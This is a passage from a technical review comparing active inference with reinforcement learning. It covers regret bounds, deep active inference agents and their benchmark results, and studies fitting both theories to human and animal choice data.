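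A second kind of distraction arises when an agent is learning how hidden states produce raw observations. For example, an agent might choose between a plain room with a high reward and a room with a lower reward whose walls show thousands of different pictures. It knows where each action leads, what reward each room gives and which room each picture belongs to, but not how often each picture appears. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that such an agent can prefer the room with the pictures. If there are at least 2K + 2 distinct observations, its regret grows linearly for all K episodes, so 20,002 observations are enough to distract it for 10,000 episodes. Unlike the shuffle, the pictures eventually stop being novel.

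Agents that learn which raw observations to group into one state face the same difficulty. The RL algorithm GOLF scores each candidate grouping by how well it predicts future reward, so the pictures on the wall matter only if they help predict reward. GOLF's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### How much curiosity is enough

Li, Parashar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Curiosity is Knowledge* (February 2026). They studied agents that choose among options without moving between states, and gave the information term an adjustable weight that plays the same role as w. Their main condition, sufficient curiosity, is that on every step, for at least one option, the information it offers multiplied by the weight is at least as large as its expected cost.

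The first theorem is about learning which of several hypotheses is true. If the agent is curious enough, it never incurs more than w units of cost per nat of information gained. It can gain only as much information as it lacked at the start, so its total cost is also limited. Six equally likely hypotheses leave 1.79 nats to learn, so with w = 2 the limit is about 3.6. If the wrong hypotheses also overstate the cost of the chosen options by at least 0.5 on average, 143 steps are enough to bring the belief in wrong hypotheses down to 5%. The proof limits the average of this belief over those steps, so the belief must reach 5% or lower at some point, but not necessarily at the end.

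The second theorem bounds regret when the agent is optimising an unknown smooth function. The bound has three parts: the largest weight used times the most information that T observations could provide, a term that grows with roughly √T, and the total error in the agent's estimate of cost. It doesn't always guarantee that average regret falls, because sufficient curiosity makes the first part at least as large as the total expected cost. In one test, Li and colleagues measured cost as the distance between a noisy measurement and the best value, with a noise level of 0.05. Even the best option then has an expected cost of about 0.04, so the bound grows by at least that much per step.

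The two papers agree about the lock-out example. After 800 tries, one more try of the risky action yields about 1/1,600 nats of information. If a failure costs 1, the expected cost is about 0.5, so sufficient curiosity requires a weight of about 800. An agent with w = 1 fails this condition, and the required weight grows with the number of tries. The safe action fails the other condition, because every hypothesis predicts the same cost for it. *Curiosity is Knowledge* therefore guarantees good behaviour when the weight stays above a changing threshold, and Kandemir and Çelikok show that a constant weight is eventually too small.

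They differ more on practical advice. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. In their test on a one-dimensional function, the smallest of four weights, 0.3, gave the lowest regret over five runs. Lowering the weight satisfies their condition only if expected cost falls faster than information gain. In calibrated active inference, by contrast, the weight on each nat must rise as the agent learns.

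### When the dynamics change

Kandemir and Çelikok allow goals to change in their theorems but assume that each action's consequences stay the same. If the consequences can change, even a calibrated agent can miss an improvement in an action it has abandoned, because its confidence widths do not grow when the world changes. Li and colleagues also list non-stationarity among the conditions that can weaken their guarantees.

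As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved a regret bound for active inference under changing dynamics. The other guarantee that Kandemir and Çelikok list, by Ran Wei in 2024, assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. RL has theory for changing environments, based on dynamic regret. It includes a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for environments that drift by a limited total amount. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) cites this bound as evidence that such environments are fundamentally harder than fixed ones.

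The closest results that use information concern bandits. They rely on the information ratio, whose standard form is the squared expected regret divided by the information gained. Squaring regret puts it on the same scale as information, for the same reason that calibrated active inference takes a square root. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) explains that the original ratio does not carry over to changing environments, where each step creates something new to learn, and proposes a replacement.

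*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bounds regret per step in terms of the entropy rate of the best action, which is how much new uncertainty about the best action arises on each step. In a fixed bandit with ten arms, an agent has to resolve at most ln 10, or 2.3, nats of uncertainty about which arm is best in total. If the best arm moves to another at random on 1% of pulls, 0.078 nats of new uncertainty arise on every pull, indefinitely. Changes that leave the best arm the same add nothing to this rate, but novelty rewards an agent for tracking them too.

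*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) continues this work and measures regret against the best arm in each round. It assumes that the agent knows the probability distribution that generates the changes.

The mismatch between novelty and error may matter less in a world that keeps changing. In the switching bandits, forgetting held the count for a familiar arm at about 100 when the chance of a switch was 1%. The error is then about ten times the novelty and the ratio stops growing, so a constant weight can make up the difference. Linear regret also matters less there, because no algorithm can avoid it when switches occur at a constant rate.

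This arithmetic fits the good results of active inference on switching bandits but does not guarantee them, because the weight still has to suit the rate of change. With a 0.1% chance of a switch, the count would level off near 1,000 and the weight would have to be about three times as large. Marković and colleagues' tuning for fixed and switching bandits went in the same direction.

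## Agents that learn their own world model

Most of the agents described so far started with much of their model, such as the two places where the frisbee could be. A robot with a camera starts with none of this, so it has to learn what the states are, how its actions change them and where the preferred observations occur, using only data from its own behaviour.

Both RL and active inference agents can learn a world model with neural networks. In active inference, this approach is called deep active inference. The two kinds of agent then share many methods, so the comparison depends on the information term. For that term to be useful, a network has to estimate how much it still has to learn, and acting on that estimate has to help the agent.

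### Networks have no counts

Champion, Grześ and colleagues reviewed eight earlier agents in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, then built their own, one network at a time. In their account, a complete agent has at least four networks. An encoder turns an observation, such as an image, into a belief about a hidden state, usually a short list of numbers with an uncertainty for each. A decoder turns a hidden state back into a predicted image. A transition network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and an action. A critic estimates the expected free energy of each action, so the agent doesn't have to search through plans.

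Training the first three networks lowers variational free energy. Accuracy here is how well the decoder reproduces the image, and complexity is how far the encoder's belief lies from the transition network's prediction. Dreamer, a family of model-based RL agents, learns its world model with much the same objective, so this half of active inference does not distinguish it from RL.

The difference is in how the agent scores actions. The bandit and grid-world agents computed information gain from counts, but ordinary training gives a neural network a single best value for each weight and no counts from which to compute it. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, add that such networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, which is where an exploring agent needs to know that it is uncertain.

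Several early agents avoided the problem by leaving out the information term. Kai Ueltzhöffer's 2018 agent for the mountain car didn't use expected free energy. It lowered the free energy of its past observations, and Ueltzhöffer expressed the goal by fixing one number in the hidden state at the target position. Champion and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a game like Pac-Man, where the agent sees only an image and nobody knows which number to fix. Another agent planned with the information terms but dropped them whenever a reward was available.

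Tschantz and colleagues kept the information gain term and estimated it with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on different batches of the same data. The information gain is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If five networks all make the same prediction, the two entropies are equal and the gain is zero, however noisy the prediction is. If they make five widely separated predictions, the gain is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. This measure therefore gives an agent no reason to keep watching random static once its networks all make the same prediction about it.

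Their agent sampled 700 action sequences, kept the best 70, sampled again around those, and repeated this for seven rounds before each move. Within a single episode, it solved a mountain-car task that gave a reward only at the goal. In a task where random movements often caught a ball in a cup, it did no better than an agent that did not seek information. It also learned to make a simulated cheetah run and flip from much less data than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) needed. But SAC learns no model, so the agent may have needed less data because it had a model, not because it sought information.

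A third option is to add information gain explicitly as an exploration bonus. In 2022, Tim Schneider and colleagues built a robot agent that maximised expected reward plus β times the information gained about its model's parameters. Champion and colleagues list the assumptions under which this equals minimising expected free energy, among them that the robot observes the state exactly and that the noise in the dynamics does not depend on the parameters being learned. RL researchers had already used such bonuses for years. In *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), Akgül, Baykal and colleagues conclude that active inference methods for control have in practice largely rederived them.

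### An information term that penalised information

Champion and colleagues tested their agent on images of squares, ellipses and hearts. The agent could move the shape up, down, left or right, and had to take squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When the shape crossed the bottom edge, the agent received a larger reward the closer the shape was to the correct corner, and a negative reward if it was on the wrong side. If the shape didn't cross within 50 moves, the agent received a penalty of 1.

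After 500,000 training steps, a version of the agent that maximised reward alone scored 0.99. The version that minimised expected free energy scored −0.02, because it had learned to choose "down" almost every time. Always choosing "down" scores 0 on average, since as many shapes start on the left as on the right, while repeating any other action never reaches the bottom edge and scores −1. In another experiment, the agent maximised reward for 200,000 steps, and its reward dropped sharply when the researchers then added only 1% of the information term to its objective.

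The cause is in the formula for the term, which Champion and colleagues took from a 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Karl Friston and which much of deep active inference uses. In their implementation, the score of an action is

G = KL[predicted hidden state ‖ hidden state inferred after the observation] − ψ × reward

where ψ is the precision of the preferences. The agent picks the action with the lowest G, so it favours actions whose results match its predictions. A curious agent would do the opposite.

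The T-maze cue shows how the sign comes to be reversed. Before the cue, the rat gives each arm a probability of 0.5, and afterwards it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Information gain averages the log ratio of the new belief to the old one, using the new belief as the weights:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

The approximation uses the old belief as the weights instead:

0.5 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.51

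A helpful cue therefore counts as a loss of 0.51 nats, while a broken cue that leaves the belief unchanged counts as 0. Champion and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation with exact tables that the standard expression can rise as the beliefs before and after an observation become more similar.

Raising ψ improved the agent's performance by making the term too small to matter. With ψ = 1,000 and a larger critic, the agent minimising expected free energy scored 0.94, compared with 1.0 for pure reward maximisation.

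Champion and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear what form the information term should take in deep active inference. Their result is stronger evidence against this approximation than against curiosity, because the ensemble measure compares entropies and can never be negative when calculated exactly. But it does make older successes harder to interpret. They also found that the definition of expected free energy varied between papers, and they struggled to reproduce some published results, including a well-known 2020 agent's results on one of its two tasks.

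### A last layer that knows where it has been

Nuijten and de Vries reported a more favourable result in November 2026. Their agent learns from scratch a hidden state, its dynamics and how it produces observations. It learns a single best value for each weight in the earlier layers of its networks, but a full probability distribution over the weights of the last layer. The last layer is a linear regression on the features that the earlier layers calculate, so Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for that distribution.

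For a state and action with features φ, the information gain about the dynamics is

(d / 2) · ln(1 + φᵀSφ), with S = (αI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹

Here d is the number of dimensions of the hidden state, Φ holds the features of every transition in the agent's data, I is the identity matrix and α sets how uncertain the agent is at the start. The formula again provides something like a count of the agent's past movements. If α is 1 and a single feature, of size 1, describes one kind of movement, then φᵀSφ is 1/(n + 1) after n such movements. For a pendulum, where d is 3, the gain is 1.04 nats for a movement the agent has never made, 0.14 after it has made the movement nine times and 0.015 after 99 times.

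The agent plans by imagining 16 trajectories of 40 steps each and calculating how a slight change to each action would affect the score. It adjusts the actions this way ten times, carries out the first action and plans again. It has no critic and no stored policy.

The four tasks are standard control problems in which the agent must build up momentum to reach the goal. It must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, drive a car up a hill (the mountain car), raise the tip of a two-jointed pendulum above a line (the acrobot), and swing up and balance a pole on a cart. The reward is sparse: it is about −6.9 everywhere except near the goal, where it rises to about 0, so it gives the agent no guidance until the agent has found the goal.

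Nuijten and de Vries compared the agent with four RL methods. PETS learns an ensemble of networks and plans with it, much as Tschantz and colleagues did but for reward alone. A second version of PETS adds a bonus where its networks disagree, with the weight of the bonus tuned separately for each task. MBPO trains a policy on short imagined trajectories, and SAC learns without a model. Each method had 10 episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps, in each of 10 runs. The table gives the share of the tenth episode that the system spent in the goal region:

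| Task | Active inference | Same agent, no information terms | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 0% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 8% | 5% |

The first two columns give the clearest comparison, because the two agents share a model and a planner. Without the information terms, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth episode on three of the tasks, although random actions sometimes did. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, this agent rates every plan it can simulate as equally good, so it stays near its starting point. It visited 0.2% of the acrobot's possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent. The information terms had less influence on the full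 agent as its model improved. By the tenth episode on the pendulum, they added about 0.03 nats per step, while the preference term could change by 6.9.

On the cart-pole, random actions swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes, so the active inference agent finds the goal without exploring deliberately, and removing its information terms made no difference. Even without those terms, it stayed in the goal region more than twice as long as PETS, which also plans for reward alone, so something besides curiosity must explain the gap. The active inference agent retrained its model every 100 steps and planned 40 steps ahead, whereas PETS retrained once per episode and planned 25 steps ahead. PETS also had smaller networks than in its published version. The same differences could account for part of the active inference agent's lead on the pendulum and the acrobot.

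Time in the goal region does not separate the methods on the mountain car task. A car that rolls past the hilltop comes to rest inside that region, so a car taking random actions spends 32% of its time there. Nuijten and de Vries had originally planned to count successful runs, but changed the measure after seeing that random actions usually passed the acrobot test. By the original measure, their agent beat PETS with the bonus on the mountain car, succeeding in 20 of 20 runs against 10, but not clearly on the acrobot, where the counts were 20 and 18.

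As in the regret theorems, the weight on information, here called τ, is the inverse of the precision of the preferences. In this design, active inference is therefore model-based RL with a particular exploration bonus. The remaining claim is the practical one that a single scale works on every task. With τ from 0.1 to 1, the agent succeeded in all six runs on each of the three tasks tested. With τ = 10, it kept exploring instead of staying at the goal, and succeeded in four of six runs on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole. The best bonus weights for PETS were 10, 1, 0.1 and 0 on the four tasks, and with a weight of 1 or 10 it failed every time on the cart-pole.

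This comparison is indirect, because the two methods differ in more than the weight. Nuijten and de Vries also expect the best scale to change on larger problems, since information gain grows with the number of dimensions and the preference does not. They chose the scale by hand and gave the agent the reward function, so it had to learn only where the rewarding observations occur. All four tasks have smooth dynamics. When the researchers put walls beside the cart, every method failed in all six runs, because the model could not represent a collision.

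With a dense reward that rose steadily towards the goal, the agent without information terms succeeded in all 10 runs on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. PETS succeeded in six runs on the pendulum and seven on the cart-pole, not significantly different from the full agent's 10 and nine. Seeking information helped when the reward didn't guide the agent towards the goal, as exploration bonuses do in RL.

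### A model made of objects

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, did without neural networks. Their agent, also called AXIOM, starts from the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and occasionally interact. It learns four mixture models, each of which sorts data into clusters:

1. One groups the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, colour and size.
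2. One sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
3. One describes movement as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share.
4. One learns which pattern and which reward follow when objects of certain types are a certain distance apart and the agent takes a certain action.

When a new piece of data fits no existing cluster well enough, the agent adds a cluster. Every 500 frames, it tests whether it can merge clusters. For example, if it has lost points for missing a ball at several places along the bottom of the screen, merging those events gives it a rule about the whole bottom edge. The agent updates its beliefs after every frame and doesn't need to store old frames.

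The agent chooses plans by their expected reward and by how much it would learn from them about the fourth model. The paper's formula subtracts the information gain from the reward, which would make the agent avoid information. This is probably a misprint, because Heins and colleagues describe the agent as drawn to informative states.

They built ten simple games, called Gameworld, and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. The rivals were BBF, a model-free RL method designed to learn from little data, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model. The table gives total reward, averaged over ten runs, with the last column showing AXIOM without its information term:

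| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

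AXIOM had the highest score of the three in six games and tied for the highest in two. Heins and colleagues write that it matched or beat both rivals in every game, but its average scores in Cross and Drive were lower than theirs. Its model had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. AXIOM took roughly 270 to 550 milliseconds per step to update its model and plan, compared with 1,040 for DreamerV3 and 135 for BBF, which does not plan.

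The version without the information term had a higher average score in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but in Cross and Drive they are large. The version without the term also beat both RL methods in every game except Bounce. The information term therefore cannot explain AXIOM's lead, and the assumptions about objects are the more likely reason. Heins and colleagues explain that the term draws the agent to states that are informative but carry a penalty. With only 10,000 steps, the agent has little time to make up the reward it lost while learning.

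The games suit those assumptions because the researchers designed them around single-coloured objects with simple motion and rare interactions. The researchers acknowledge that they built in the agent's core assumptions instead of having it discover them. BBF and DreamerV3 eventually improved at the games they had failed to learn within 10,000 steps. The agent's results are good evidence that the right built-in structure reduces the data an agent needs, but weaker evidence about expected free energy.

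### Active inference without a world model

Akgül and colleagues went further and removed the world model. They started from distributional RL, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of its future return instead of the average. For example, an action that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same average as one that always returns 0.5, but a different distribution. These distributions contain some information about what happens next, which the agent would otherwise need a transition model to predict.

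Their derivation also changes active inference. In the usual version, the designer replaces the model's prediction of observations with the preferred distribution but keeps the links between observations and hidden states. Akgül and colleagues treat this replacement as an intervention in a causal model, which cuts those links because hidden states no longer influence observations that are set from outside. The information gain about hidden states depends on the links, so it drops out of the objective. The agent still learns to predict, seeks preferred observations and keeps its actions varied, which they compare to maximum-entropy RL on a learned model.

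The practical algorithm, DAIF, replaces the learned model with a network that encodes each state and action as an uncertain estimate of the return distribution. The researchers left out the term for varied actions because adding noise to the actions worked better. They acknowledge that DAIF has no explicit expected free energy and no separate term for information. Any curiosity comes indirectly from the agent's uncertainty about the spread of its returns.

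The tests of DAIF covered 19 continuous control tasks, including soft robots, simulated walking bodies and five tasks in which the agent saw only images. The methods were ranked by learning speed within each of three groups of tasks, with 1 as the fastest. DAIF's average ranks were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9, compared with 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9 for the same algorithm without the active inference component. These ranks don't measure how much faster DAIF learned. DAIF needed about 12% more computing time than ordinary distributional methods.

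A test in a small grid world suggests that DAIF helps by compressing the state to what matters for reward. The agent saw two coordinates, but only one combination of them affected its movement and reward. As the grid grew, DAIF kept finding the best state, while a standard distributional method and a model-based method both failed. When the grid couldn't be simplified this way, DAIF did no better than plain distributional RL at long distances. This compression is almost the opposite of curiosity about everything, and designers can build it into an RL agent without using the concept of free energy.

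### Changed colours and changed rules

Nearly all these experiments measured how fast an agent learns a world that stays the same. The pendulum's weight was constant between episodes, and the rules did not change in the shapes task of Champion and colleagues or in the 19 tasks used to test DAIF. DAIF uses a stabilising technique that Akgül and others developed for RL under non-stationary dynamics, but DAIF was not tested under such dynamics.

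Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM by changing the colour or shape of every object after 5,000 steps, halfway through the game Explode. New shapes hardly affected the agent, because it still recognised each type of object. When the colours changed, it created new object types and had to learn how they behaved, so its score dipped slightly before recovering. If the researchers told the agent in advance that colours might change, it could identify objects by shape alone and keep using what it had learned about them.

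Changing an object's colour changes only how the world looks, as if a sensor had started reporting differently. An agent that recognises the object in its new colour can keep its model of the dynamics. It would have to correct that model if objects looked the same but started to move differently or carry different rewards. The test does not show how quickly AXIOM would do this.

Nuijten and de Vries' agent may adapt poorly to changed dynamics because it retrains on all the data it has ever collected. If the pendulum became heavier after ten episodes, or 3,000 steps, the next 100 steps would make up about 3% of the data, and the retrained model would still mostly describe the lighter pendulum. The agent's curiosity would not help, because for given features, S depends on where the agent has been, not on whether its predictions came true. The information gain would therefore stay low in the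 places where the model had become wrong.

Nuijten and de Vries suggest updating the last layer after every observation, which would remove the delay of up to 100 steps but not the weight of the old data. To remove that weight, the agent would need to forget old data or start a new model, as RL researchers do with windows and restarts. Neither forgetting nor restarting follows from minimising expected free energy.

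## Which account fits human and animal behaviour

Simulations show how well an agent could do by following each theory. To test whether people and animals behave like either kind of agent, researchers record their choices and check which theory predicts them better. Active inference has done better in several of these comparisons, but mostly against simple forms of RL.

### Testing a model on recorded choices

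A behavioural model assigns a probability to each option a person could choose next. Researchers fit the model by finding the parameter values, such as a learning rate and a precision, that make the person's actual choices most probable. Suppose someone makes 200 choices between two slot machines. A model that always gives each machine a probability of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of 200 × ln 0.5 ≈ −139. A model that gives the chosen machine a probability of 0.7 each time has a log-likelihood of about −71, which is a much better fit.

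Extra parameters always improve the fit, even if they capture nothing but luck, so researchers penalise them. The two usual scores are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, and a lower score is better on both:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the highest probability the model can give to those choices. With 200 choices, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve the AIC and by more than 2.6 to improve the BIC, so the two scores can rank models differently. Researchers then estimate the share of people in a group whom each model describes best.

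When one model fits people's choices best, the researcher should check the result with a recovery test, which means simulating choices from each model and fitting every model to them. If the model that produced the simulated data doesn't fit it best, a rival's better fit to human data is weak evidence for the rival. The researcher should also simulate choices from the best-fitting model and compare them with people's choices, because a model can fit better than its rivals and still describe behaviour poorly.

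### Learning faster when the world changes faster

In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues reported that people learn faster when reward probabilities are volatile (change often) than when they are stable. Many later studies found the same effect. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average Rescorla–Wagner learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. People can also keep separate learning rates for gains and losses. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* (2017) found that the learning rate for wins rose when wins were volatile, and likewise for losses.

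The best learning rate depends on noise as well as volatility. Suppose a machine's average payout drifts by about 1 point between pulls, and random noise moves each payout by about 10 points. The Kalman filter, the standard solution to this problem, gives a best learning rate of about 0.10. If the drift doubles to 2 points, the best rate rises to 0.18. If the noise then doubles to 20 points, the best rate falls back to 0.10. Either drift or noise can produce a surprising payout, so a person who overlooks the noise will mistake random variation for change and learn too fast.

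Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, built a learner that estimates volatility and noise together. They argue that earlier findings, such as those on learning in anxious people, are harder to interpret because researchers had often studied one factor alone. Experiments that vary the two separately suggest that people adjust to volatility better than to noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), 70 people learned faster when outcomes were more volatile but did not learn more slowly when outcomes were noisier. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, also varied volatility and noise independently, first with 80 people and then with 160.

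People do not always learn faster in volatile environments. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) found no such effect when averaging trial-by-trial learning rates (p = 0.92), possibly because the Behrens design has 120 stable trials and 170 volatile ones. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults learned more slowly in the volatile environment but chose more randomly, which helped them collect more reward. *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* (2026) found that volatility and noise both lowered the learning rate when people had to learn how much effort to exert.

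These results count against RL models with one fixed learning rate, but they don't favour active inference over RL in general. Adjusting a learning rate is a matter of inference, and an agent can make that inference whatever its goals. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) reports that the volatile Kalman filter fits human choices better than rival models. The filter doesn't use expected free energy, and it corrects its estimate of volatility in much the same way as Rescorla–Wagner corrects its estimate of reward.

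### The two-step task

Two direct comparisons of the theories use the two-step task. A person first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its usual second pair of options with probability 0.7, and to the other option's usual pair with probability 0.3. The person then chooses from that pair, and this choice either pays or doesn't. The chances of payment drift slowly throughout.

The two-step task separates learners who plan from learners who repeat what worked. Suppose a learner's first choice leads to a pair of options it rarely leads to, and the learner's choice from that pair is rewarded. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat its first choice. A model-based learner switches, because the other first option leads to the rewarded pair more often. The standard RL account is a hybrid model that mixes the two strategies in proportions fitted to each person.

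Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, fitted the hybrid model and four versions of active inference to existing data. The table gives the estimated share of people whom the active inference family described better:

| Dataset | People | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
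| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 41–50% | 65–66% |

Active inference fit people's choices clearly better than reinforcement learning on the Magic Carpet and Spaceship datasets, where the instructions gave people intuitive reasons for how the task worked. People in these datasets also planned more. On the other datasets, the two scores gave conflicting results, and people's choices showed more model-free habit, which the active inference models could not produce.

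People in the two winning datasets also tended to visit one pair several times and then switch to the other, whether or not their choices had been rewarded. Some said they did this deliberately, and it looks like information-seeking. Simulated active inference agents showed the pattern weakly, and the hybrid model didn't show it. For about half of all participants, the fitted preference strength was low enough for information gain to affect their choices.

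However, the models differ in more than their objectives. Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that the active inference models learn whole probability distributions while the hybrid model learns single estimates, so either learning or action selection could explain the better fit. All but one of the active inference models could also forget options the person hadn't chosen lately, and the one that couldn't scored very badly. The hybrid model doesn't include this kind of forgetting.

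The models also plan the first choice differently. The hybrid model values each pair by its better option, while the active inference models add up the scores of both options. If the options in one pair are rewarded 75% and 25% of the time, and both options in the other pair are rewarded 50% of the time, the hybrid model gives the first pair a higher value, but the active inference models assign both pairs the same expected reward. Active inference theory does not require adding the scores. A fair test of the objectives would give an RL model the same beliefs and forgetting as the active inference models, and have both plan the first choice in the same way.

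*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues, 2025) also modelled reaction times. It combined each theory with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when the options' scores are further apart. Active inference fitted an estimated 90% of people better by BIC and 92% by AIC. But the data came from 23 of the 24 people in Magic Carpet, so this is a reanalysis rather than a replication.

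In their recovery tests, model comparison selected the hybrid model whenever that model had generated the simulated data, but it often selected a simpler version of the active inference model when the full version had. The comparison is therefore better at distinguishing the two families than at identifying how people learn within active inference. The winning model also predicted reaction times for the second choice but not the first, which Garrido-Pérez and colleagues attribute to the design of the task.

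Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that under some conditions a model-free strategy can produce behaviour that looks model-based on the two-step task.

### Explore-exploit tasks

Ryan Smith's group at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research uses active inference to study psychiatric conditions. Participants play 20 games, each with 16 choices among three options whose chances of winning stay fixed within a game. A good player tries all three and then settles on the best. In *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested 83 people with substance use disorders and 48 healthy people twice, a year apart. Both times, the people with substance use disorders learned more slowly from losses.

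That study used active inference to measure people and did not compare it with RL. Hakimi, Chou and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders*, fitting eight active inference models and seven RL models to 443 people's choices. An active inference model came out best, with near-certainty. The option it rated most probable was the one people chose on 67% of trials, against 33% for guessing, and all five of its parameters passed the recovery test.

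All seven RL models were variants of Rescorla–Wagner, though. These models store an estimate for each option but not its uncertainty, so they can't deliberately seek out the less familiar option. The result is good evidence that people's choices depend on their uncertainty, or on forgetting, which the winning model also included, but it doesn't show that people minimise expected free energy. The task also didn't require people to detect change, because the researchers told them when a new game began.

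In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people a task closer to the T-maze. A safe path always yielded six apples. A risky path yielded an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one, and the context changed at random on each of 120 trials. Participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context, and they usually did. Active inference had a better BIC than basic model-free and model-based RL.

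Paying the ranger also yields the most apples on average. Without the ranger's information, either path yields six on average. A person who pays, then takes the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, averages 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.8. An RL agent that plans over its beliefs would also pay once it had learned these averages.

The winning model also had separate free weights for reward, information about the context and information about the payoffs. With both information weights set to zero, it seeks only reward. Its success therefore doesn't test active inference's distinctive claim that a single objective combines all three, with a fixed trade-off between information, measured in nats, and preferences.

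At a reviewer's request, Zhang and colleagues added a comparison of their model's predictions with people's choices. The two matched well overall, but late in the experiment people still occasionally took the risky path in the bad context, while the model did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had forgotten the payoffs and were checking them again.

### Do people seek information for its own sake?

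*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck et al., 2019) compares simulated agents that seek novelty, for example by learning how often a risky option gives a reward, with agents that seek information about the hidden state. The two kinds of curiosity produce different behaviour and can favour opposite choices. In the apple task, a person gains novelty by sampling the risky path and learns the hidden state by paying the ranger.

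*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, 2026) reports an experiment in which 194 people explored without immediate reward. There were four tables, each with a pair of decks, and participants turned over cards to learn which deck in each pair held more cards of a given colour. On each turn, they chose between two of the tables. A test at a random later time paid $0.25 for each correct answer.

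Expected information gain predicted people's choices less well than a simpler quantity, their current uncertainty about each table. The two measures differ when the two decks on a table are almost identical. People remain uncertain about such a table however many cards they have seen, and they kept going back to it even though one more card reveals little.

People also chose the table they knew better when their total uncertainty about the two tables exceeded about 1.28 nats, out of a possible 1.39. This happened on about a fifth of trials. Avoiding uncertainty made decisions faster and did not harm learning, and Abir and colleagues conclude that it saves mental effort. Neither an active inference agent nor an RL agent with an information bonus would do this unless its model included the effort of thinking.

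The Horizon task tests whether exploration depends on how much use a person can make of what they learn. The computer dictates the first four choices between two options, and then the person makes a short or long series of free choices. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* describes the usual measure of exploration in this task as the difference between the short and long conditions on the first free choice. Robert Wilson and colleagues, who designed the task, reported in 2014 that people favour the less familiar option more when they have more choices left.

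A Bayes-adaptive RL agent would also explore more when more choices remain, as in the earlier example of the unfamiliar machine. Under the active inference rule for bandits, an option's score doesn't depend on how many choices remain, so the rule predicts no difference. An active inference agent that plans several steps ahead could explore more when more choices remain, but unlike the Bayes-adaptive agent, it would still give up some reward for information on its last choice.

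Other experiments could separate the theories. One would let people give up a small reward to look at something irrelevant, like the coin in the T-maze, and test whether they give up as much, measured in nats, as they do for useful information. Another would offer two places with equal rewards, one of which gives clearer observations of a state that doesn't matter. Only the active inference agent would give up some reward to go there.

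As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a contest on human choices between active inference and a Bayesian RL model that plans over its beliefs. The nearest equivalent is the foraging study by Hodson and colleagues, and its animals were simulated. Meanwhile, RL researchers have found models of human exploration that do better than the usual ones:

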